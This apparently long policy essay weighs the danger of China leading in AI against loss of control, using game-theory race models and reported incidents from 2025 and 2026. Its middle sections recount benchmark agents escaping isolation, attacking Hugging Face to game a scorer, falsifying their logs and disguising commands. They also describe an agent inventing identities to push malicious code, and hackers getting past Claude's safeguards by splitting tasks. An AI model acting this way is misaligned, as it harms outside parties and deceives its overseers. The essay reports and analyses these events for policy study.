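Mueller notes in his Perry World House paper that protecting most targets may achieve little if one remains exposed, because attackers can choose among laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and researchers. The costs of protection also come up front, and tighter security can slow a country's own research. The more a government expects to gain from being first, the less willing it will be to accept that delay, so rideout may be hardest to adopt in the countries that most need it.

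Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does less to prevent loss of control. It is not meant to restrict the pace of development, so a company that was going to build a misaligned system might still build it. Stronger defenses against Chinese AI weapons could also help contain a rogue American AI, but they would help less if that AI was already running them.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are a normal feature of complex technological systems. Jackson's argument gives a government that cares only about winning a good reason to invest in safety, but it applies only to accidents from which a country can recover.

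### A worked example

The following illustrative game uses invented numbers. Two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. Winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth −1, and loss of control is worth −10 to both. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If only one races, loss of control occurs with probability *r*, and otherwise the racer wins. If both race, the probability of loss of control is *p*, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.

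A state that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 1 − 11*r*. Its restrained rival has an expected payoff of −(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = −1 − 9*r*. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with −10*p*.

A state therefore does better by racing against a restrained rival if 1 − 11*r* is more than 0, so when *r* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. It does better by racing against a rival that is also racing if −10*p* is more than −1 − 9*r*, or equivalently if 10(*p* − *r*) is less than 1 − *r*.

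| *r* and *p* | Racing alone | Restraint while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −1.00 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | −0.10 | −1.90 | −1.50 | Copy the rival |
| 0.10 and 0.25 | −0.10 | −1.90 | −2.50 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −1, although both would get 0 if they held back. A promise to hold back would not be enough, because each state would gain by breaking it.

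At 0.10 and 0.15, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint is stable if they trust each other, but at these values a state should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will too. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still race if each is only 70 percent sure that the other will hold back.

At 0.10 and 0.25, a second racer adds so much danger that each state holds back even if its rival races. The states don't need a treaty to hold back, provided both governments know the odds.

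A state whose rival is racing compares its risk of losing the race with the extra danger its own racing would add, so the total danger can be enormous without changing its choice. If the probability of losing control were 0.50 with one state racing and 0.54 with both, the second state's expected payoff would be −5.5 if it held back and −5.4 if it raced. Two states that were already racing would therefore continue, even though they were more likely than not to lose control.

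The game also supports Frelinger and Mueller's emphasis on the first-mover advantage. Suppose winning is worth only 0.5 and a rival's win −0.5, while the probability that AI escapes control remains 0.05 if one state races and 0.10 if both do. Racing alone is then worth −0.025. Against a racer, restraint is worth −0.975 and racing −1. Restraint is now narrowly better in both cases. Convincing governments that coming second is tolerable can therefore discourage racing as much as making AI safer.

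Governments in this game still have to compare the two threats. If loss of control has a payoff of −2 instead of −10, racing is the best choice even at probabilities of 0.10 and 0.25. A government that fears its rival almost as much as losing control will therefore race at the same odds that would persuade another government to stop. Either government could hold the view that competition causes both dangers.

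### RAND's models

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a similar choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of the two countries develops AGI and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is also positive because a country can benefit from AGI built elsewhere. If only one country accelerates, the other develops AGI with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

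Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game in which each does best by copying the other.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 4 and *x* be 0.25, so accelerating alone adds 1.5 to a country's expected payoff before *c* is subtracted. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate and expect 6 each, though they would expect 7 each if both held back. If *c* is 2, accelerating alone lowers a country's expected payoff from 7 to 6.5, so mutual restraint can last. But if one country accelerates anyway, the other expects 5 if it also accelerates and 3.5 if it holds back.

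In this model, holding back is never the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* is. Both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that the results would change if two racers created more risk than one. The worked game includes that extra risk, so it has a case in which both states hold back without an agreement.

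The cost *c* covers misuse, uncontrolled AGI and instability between great powers. Combining them fits the view that the race is the main danger, since all three get worse when countries accelerate. It also means a government can't use the model to decide whether to spend its next dollar on preventing war or on alignment.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. A country tempted to accelerate compares its possible gain from AGI with the returns it would give up. In the example where *c* is 1, accelerating alone has a net gain of 0.5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as a country earns about 0.06 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be 0.5. The model keeps the chance constant, but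 the comparison suggests that a deal made while AGI looked distant could collapse as it approached.

Repetition also lets each country threaten to punish a breach of the agreement by accelerating permanently. This threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better under mutual restraint than mutual acceleration. It is useless if neither country can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential.

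Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is each country's dominant strategy. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to prevent an aggressive bid for power, whereas in Root's basic game both countries sabotage each other and end up poorer.

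Repeated interaction also makes things worse in Root's model but can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Policymakers shouldn't conclude from either that repeated dealings with China will or won't build trust. The models agree more closely about shared danger. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment, misuse and proliferation, they can create conditions for cooperation. If this is right, evidence that AI is hard to control could make agreement with China easier.

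Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. In their Perry World House paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. That might reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but a civilian AI system could still escape control.

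### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that, in the worked game, the United States puts *r* at 0.10 and *p* at 0.25, while China puts them at 0.05 and 0.10. The United States holds back and China races. If the American estimates are right, China gets −0.10 and the United States gets −1.90, when both could have had 0. Racing in response would leave the United States with −2.50. Its best hope is to convince China that the danger is greater than China thinks, although Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a trick.

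Small disagreements about *p* can matter as much as large ones. When *r* is 0.10, the best response to a racing rival switches from racing to holding back once *p* passes 0.19, so governments that estimate *p* at 0.18 and 0.20 should adopt opposite policies. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of losing control of AGI that precisely, so officials could easily choose the estimate that supports what they already wanted to do.

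The models also treat each country as a single player. An American president who prefers restraint may not be able to impose it on companies that are racing each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide these choices, which fits a national AGI project better than today's competition between private companies.

Finally, the countries may have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about using them widely. They also note that a country could benefit from coming second if it can learn from the leader's work. China might then choose not to race even if it thought AGI was perfectly safe. If the American government wrongly believed that China was trying to win, it would be racing mostly against its own companies.

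## What evidence from 2025 and 2026 says about each threat

Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AGI or the value of reaching it first, but events can support or undermine the assumptions behind estimates of either. In 2025, Chinese hackers used an American model to run an espionage campaign. In 2026, AI agents at several organizations took unauthorized actions. Analysts have estimated how far behind China is, and they disagree about whether it is trying to build AGI at all.

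### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The company relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but meant to keep each agent cut off from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could install software from a shared server, and they found ways to use it to message each other and reach the internet.

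Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain limited private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

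OpenAI's security alerts caught the activity on July 19, eight days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage on the same server in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. The company rebuilt the server and resumed the tests.

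METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, and the attack did not improve their scores. Before METR's finding, the agents had appeared to be stealing answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the benchmark, and quoted an employee there who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

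This motive makes the incident look less like an attempted takeover, but some details are still worrying. Agents joined the attack even after recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contain commands disguised as other commands, all on a small scale. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and it warns that such agents are often unreliable.

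OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly cheated in complex ways, such as hunting for hidden files, and the training reinforced the cheating. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. Models in *AI 2027* become misaligned in a similar way.

Badly designed tests also contributed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a benchmark, but AI agents doing ordinary work will also meet problems they cannot solve.

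### AISI's tests and two later models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, though most of its actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

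That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American reports that this was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

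AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge, but in others an agent broke the limits despite having the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. An agent that mistook a real maintainer for part of the exercise would be dangerous, but its actions would be weaker evidence of hidden aims than if it had known he was real.

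The problem continued after July. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is evidence that newer models can still behave this way, but also that a developer can notice and respond before release.

By contrast, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, as "low". A developer's rating of its own model is weaker evidence than an outside investigation. But the rating does not contradict what happened in July, because a model can cheat on tests fairly often and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

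### From unauthorized action to takeover

People could still stop the agents in both July cases. OpenAI began ending the test runs on July 19 and later locked away the main model's weights. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert. The agents had escaped their limits, in OpenAI's case for more than a week, but the worst scenarios require AI that people cannot stop even after discovering what it is doing.

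The July agents also had narrower goals than Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, whose goals include avoiding shutdown and controlling its successor. The agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to pass a test. Someone skeptical of takeover can reasonably say that this was the old problem of software exploiting a badly specified goal, in a system that had become very good at hacking.

The line between agents that gather power to improve a test score and agents that want power for its own sake is not always clear. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. They also picked up goals from each other. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Even if a group of agents gathers power only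 for a test score, it could cause some of the same trouble as a group that wants power for its own sake.

A more capable group of agents might hide inside an AI company, tamper with the monitoring and recruit newer models as the company handed more of its work to AI. Agent-4 gets a similar opportunity when OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity. The July agents gained access that would have helped with such a plan, but METR's findings suggest they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the people running the company. Fooling people for months would be much harder, although falsified transcripts could mislead a human reader too.

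In *AI 2027*, AI systems stop reasoning in English shortly before they become dangerous. Encouragingly, the July agents still reasoned in rough but mostly readable English, so investigators could reconstruct what they had done and why. One agent described its attack as "arguably unauthorized". Readable reasoning is a safeguard only if someone reads it in time, and OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring it.

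### An obedient AI in the hands of a rival

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by breaking the job into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made up some of its results, which made it less useful to the hackers.

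The campaign supports the claim that China will use powerful AI against other countries without waiting for AGI. It is weaker evidence that China must not take the lead, because the attackers used an American model, made by Anthropic. A two-year American lead would not have stopped them unless Anthropic had also kept them from using the model.

The evidence on Chinese models is similar. In *Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026), Daniel Remler attributes risks to them in three areas: military power and hacking, censorship and influence, and other countries' economic dependence on China. He argues that officials should judge these risks in absolute terms rather than by who is ahead in an "AI race", according to *Sharper* (2026), a digest of CNAS's work on China. For example, a free Chinese model can help a foreign government censor its critics regardless of how far ahead the best American model is.

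### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China's best models less than a year behind America's, but they do not all measure the same thing. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cites the research organization Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber tasks and two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic says American systems are "at least several months" ahead and calls such estimates necessarily uncertain. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article published by The Cipher Brief, puts the gap at 2 to 3 months.

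These figures are weak evidence about models that companies have not released. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so a comparison of released models would not have included it. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic thinks they are increasingly keeping their best ones private. For automating AI research, the gap between the best internal models matters most, but outsiders cannot easily compare them.

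A lead of the same number of months also gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. At the speed OpenBrain reaches by June in *AI 2027*, a two-month lead equals two years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. The real gap could stay at seven months while the capability difference between the two countries' systems grows much larger.

China is much further behind in making chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This understates the American advantage in one respect, because it leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon make. Chinese factories lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips require.

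But Chinese companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a separate estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Washington has instead loosened some of them. *Sharper* notes that the Trump administration now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which two CNAS researchers consider a threat to a key American advantage.

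Chinese companies might seem surprisingly close, given how few chips of their own they have. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes in the controls and to distillation. The Cipher Brief article instead concludes that the controls are becoming less effective and do not offset China's strengths in robotics, electricity and rapid AI adoption. Both could be right, since better enforcement might hold back Chinese models without much slowing their use in factories.

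### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to the same House committee as Mahmood, says Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). China's 15th Five-Year Plan does mention AGI, but cautiously, promising to "explore" ways of developing it. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

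The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research organization in Washington, thinks China's commitment to AGI is already strong. It argues that AGI is now part of China's plans for national modernization and that the government's AI+ plan of August 2025 set targets linked to it. If Trivium China is right that the Five-Year Plan was the first to name AGI explicitly, those targets must have referred to AGI only indirectly. The Jamestown Foundation also points to local programs to develop AGI, which began in Beijing and some provinces in 2020.

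*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS paper, considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and concludes that the approach is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide AI development there as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), a news report on the paper in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, adds that the paper's author, Jacob Stokes, does not consider AGI a formal national goal in China, although some Chinese companies and institutions describe it as a long-term aim.

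China might also reach AGI by a different route. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has documented state support for "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. Some researchers think robots could help AI learn how the world works in a way that text cannot. An American intelligence agency that watched only for large language models might therefore miss signs of progress. Stokes points out that tracking AI is already harder in many ways than tracking nuclear weapons, because most of the chips, data centers and staff involved have civilian uses.

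If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, it is less likely to win by a surprise breakthrough. But it could still gain a great deal of power by adopting less capable AI quickly, as it does in Anthropic's bad scenario.

### Turning AGI into power

CNAS argues that even a country that reaches AGI first will not automatically turn it into wealth, military strength or influence. If an AGI designs an excellent warship, the country still needs a shipyard to build it, a crew that knows how to use it and a government willing to pay for it.

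A country that reaches AGI later can still benefit from it first if it adopts the technology faster. Suppose the United States reaches AGI seven months before China. If both countries then need three years to reorganize their armed forces around it, the United States finishes seven months earlier. If China needs only two years, it finishes five months before the United States.

The first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage only if it turns AGI into power quickly and then uses that power to stop its rival from catching up. CNAS's argument casts doubt on the speed, while Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons casts doubt on whether the leader could hold a rival back. CNAS also thinks the United States could try to copy or steal AGI if China built it first, and China could presumably do the same. CNAS allows that AGI could emerge gradually or without outsiders noticing, so there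 may be no clear moment at which one country comes first.

First-mover advantage is most plausible in cyberwarfare, where attackers can use new software without building anything else. If they can start using it within weeks, as Anthropic expects, a country seven months ahead could spend most of that time using an attack its rival could not match. The damage might not last, since the victim could repair its networks and improve its own AI.

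CNAS describes its analysis of human-level AI as informed speculation. Its argument is weaker if human-level systems soon design superintelligence, which might organize factories and armies much faster than people could. But the country that built the superintelligence would have to control a system far more capable than the agents that escaped OpenAI's limits in July.

### Which assumptions look stronger

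The 2026 incidents most strongly support the claim that training can produce AI agents that knowingly break limits, deceive people and cooperate without permission. Before July, much of the evidence for this came from experiments and theory. The incidents give much less support to the claim that such agents will develop lasting aims of their own and defeat every attempt to stop them.

Suppose that before July someone put the chance of agents causing serious unauthorized incidents at 40 percent. If that happened, she thought there was a 20 percent chance that agents would later develop hidden, lasting aims, and if they did, a 25 percent chance that they would defeat human efforts to control them. Together these put the chance of takeover at 2 percent. After the July incidents, she raises the first figure to 100 percent and leaves the others alone, so her estimate rises to 5 percent. That is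 more than double, but she still thinks a takeover is unlikely. If she also thinks cooperation between hundreds of agents makes them harder to stop, she should raise the 25 percent figure too.

The incidents also weaken an assumption behind Anthropic's *2028*, that whoever runs an AI system controls it. Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, accounted for most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's tests. A government that puts such agents into its armed forces may gain power over its rivals, but it cannot assume the agents will obey. The July cases involved American models, but that is not evidence that Chinese developers have better control, because they have published so little about safety.

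The evidence for treating China as the main threat is strongest on hostile use of AI and weakest on the importance of reaching AGI first. The espionage campaign happened while American companies were ahead. CNAS's account of how states turn AGI into power suggests that even if the United States reached AGI first, China could still do a great deal of harm and the United States might not gain lasting security.

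China's AI lags America's by several months, and this small gap is consistent with ranking either threat first. People who fear Chinese power see that Beijing could soon have AI nearly as capable as America's, while those who fear misaligned AI expect American developers to feel they have little time to investigate when their own agents misbehave.

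## Whether a lead over China buys time for safety

A government that fears both China and loss of control could try to widen the American lead and then use the extra time to make AI safe. If this works, the same policy addresses both threats, and it matters much less which one ranks higher. But if pursuing the lead uses up the time it was meant to provide, the government has to choose which threat to prioritize. People who agree about how dangerous China and misaligned AI are can still disagree about policy because they disagree about whether pursuing a lead would leave more time for safety work.

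### The case for a lead

A developer that is well ahead can hold back its newest model for months to fix a fault and still be in first place, but one that is only two weeks ahead can't. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in the US and China would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

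Dario Amodei had taken a similar position in 2025, when ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. He replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also depends on a lead of two months, which OpenBrain uses up replacing Agent-4 with a safer model.

Amodei thinks extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. In his September essay, he says a slowdown made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive or hack anyone, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a country should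 preserve its lead and use it to slow down later, when models are closer to those levels.

### How long a pause could last

If the leader stops improving its models completely and the rival continues at its old speed, a 4-month lead lasts 4 months and an 18-month lead lasts 18. Few governments would wait until the rival had caught up, so suppose the leader restarts work while it is still 3 months ahead. Suppose also that the rival may steal the leader's model weights on the first day of the pause, which would halve the lead.

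| Longest possible pause | 4-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Until the rival draws level | 4 months | 18 months |
| Keeping a 3-month margin | 1 month | 15 months |
| Until the rival draws level, after a theft | 2 months | 9 months |
| Keeping a 3-month margin, after a theft | None | 6 months |

A real theft might shorten the lead by more than half, or by less. The thief gets the model at once but still needs chips to run it and researchers to improve it. Theft does more harm during a pause, because a leader that keeps developing new models soon makes the stolen one obsolete.

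The leader gains no more extra time by slowing down than by stopping. At half speed, a 4-month lead lasts 8 months, but the leader makes progress that would have taken 4 months at full speed, so it gains only 4 extra months. If China kept its pace, Amodei's extra year or two would therefore use up 12 to 24 months of lead. That is the lead Anthropic hoped in May that the United States could secure by 2028, and about two to three times the present gap.

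A lead of a few months could still be useful. Researchers from METR and Redwood needed six days at OpenAI to work out much of what its agents had done in July. With a 4-month lead, a company could investigate an incident like that, repair its tests and retrain a model, but it could not count on solving alignment.

However, China might not keep its pace if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers distill American models, buy similar datasets later at a lower price, and use methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

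The estimate draws on work by the think tank IFP, which calculated that American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Such conversions are rough. Astral Codex Ten had estimated that a smaller, tenfold advantage was worth one to two years.

If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, the material Chinese developers learn from would be about six months older, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for a deal with China. mtslive had also raised this possibility in *America First*.

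Delaying releases gives up little of the lead because it doesn't slow the work inside the companies, but for the same reason it doesn't reduce the risks from that work. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. If a company stops training but keeps selling its best models, Chinese developers can keep learning from those models until they catch up.

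### Slowing the rival or going faster

A country can widen its lead by holding its rival back or by speeding up its own work, but only holding the rival back adds time for safety research. Suppose American companies are 24 months away from building an AI that nobody yet knows how to control, and China is 28 months away. If the Americans stop just short of building it and use their whole four-month lead, researchers have 28 months to learn how to control it.

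If chip controls delay China until month 42, the Americans can wait 18 months instead of 4, and researchers have 42 months in total. If American companies instead work one and a half times as fast, they get there in month 16 with a 12-month lead. Pausing for that whole year takes them only to month 28 again, so tripling the lead gives researchers no more time. If China also learns from the faster American models and stays 4 months behind, it arrives in month 20, and researchers have 8 months less than if the Americans had not sped up.

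If Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger models, going faster has one advantage, because the 12-month pause would come when researchers had the most informative models to study. But the leader would also have to stop when its next model was most valuable.

Most of what Anthropic asked for in May would slow China, through stricter chip controls and measures against distillation. But its business speeds up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) admits that being the leading company has this effect, though it also makes it easier to raise the industry's safety standards.

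### Whether the leader would stop

A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. In its May paper, Anthropic says a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it does not propose using that time for a pause. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the President treats a bigger lead as another reason to continue. President Trump has reasoned in much the same way. According to Kumari, he said that the United States was ahead of China and stressed the importance of staying ahead. KNBA, a public radio station in Alaska, reports that he called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy".

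Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds no explanation of why the company would notice this point, or why it would then stop. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

Amodei's November essay gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. A larger lead over China would weaken only the first. Someone who accepts the other two could be three years ahead and still see no reason to pause.

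The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole. If Anthropic paused development for four months, China might not overtake the United States, but OpenAI or Google could overtake Anthropic. This is one reason to coordinate the pace of development among democracies, as Amodei proposes, though he says some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he considers regulating all the leading American developers the most effective method. The magazine objects that such rules would protect Anthropic from newer companies that cannot afford to comply. This is a fair worry, but if only willing companies slowed down, the others would overtake them.

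### Whether widening the lead provokes China

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. If China responded by spending more on AI and refusing to negotiate, chip controls would provide less time for safety work than they seem to. They could also reduce the chance of a joint pause, which is attractive because it lets both countries stop without either falling behind.

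Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KNBA, says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He thinks the arguments for export controls may be sound, but he would start from the vulnerability that both sides share.

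An American company's wish for a permanent lead can give a Chinese researcher a reason to work on AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", although the competitors he has in mind include other companies that could make his skills obsolete. One engineer's post is weak evidence about government policy.

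Chinese officials have not ruled out cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to blunt China's advance, but also said the two countries should cooperate on dangers neither can manage alone. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington's remaining chip restrictions had not prevented the hotline, but it constrains Beijing far less than a limit on its own AI would.

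### From a larger lead to a slower pace

In May, Anthropic asked for a larger lead over China, and in September, Amodei called for a slowdown. These positions are consistent if American companies use the lead to slow down. Kumari reports that Amodei argues that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

Amodei would also try to widen the lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also wants AI companies to guard their model weights better, which matters more if they are about to slow down.

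This plan's weakness is its timing. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, but the swarm of AI agents he fears could arrive within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, a slowdown early enough to help against the swarm would have to rely on the lead the United States already has.

An agreement with China could provide more time, but Amodei expects it to be difficult. He told CBS News that the "hardest dilemma" was that China or another country might continue while Western companies slowed down, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

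His essay describes several levels of cooperation, from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Any agreement would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that a country could not gain an existential military advantage by breaking them. A larger lead might help, because a country 18 months ahead could discover that its rival had been cheating for 6 months and still have time to respond, while a country 4 months ahead could not.

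### The open letter and the replies

Amodei's slogan comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls the most important in years. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories warn that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace is common inside the companies, but weaker evidence that they will slow down, because supporting the ability to slow down is much easier than slowing down.

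The replies to Amodei's essay were also easy to make. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him about pacing and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man fully endorsed the plan. According to thezvi, the companies have since let evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders will find it harder to confirm that a company has slowed down.

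The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the US and Chinese governments to use their September dialogue to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work by the time Amodei published his essay. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was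 confident in its additional safeguards.

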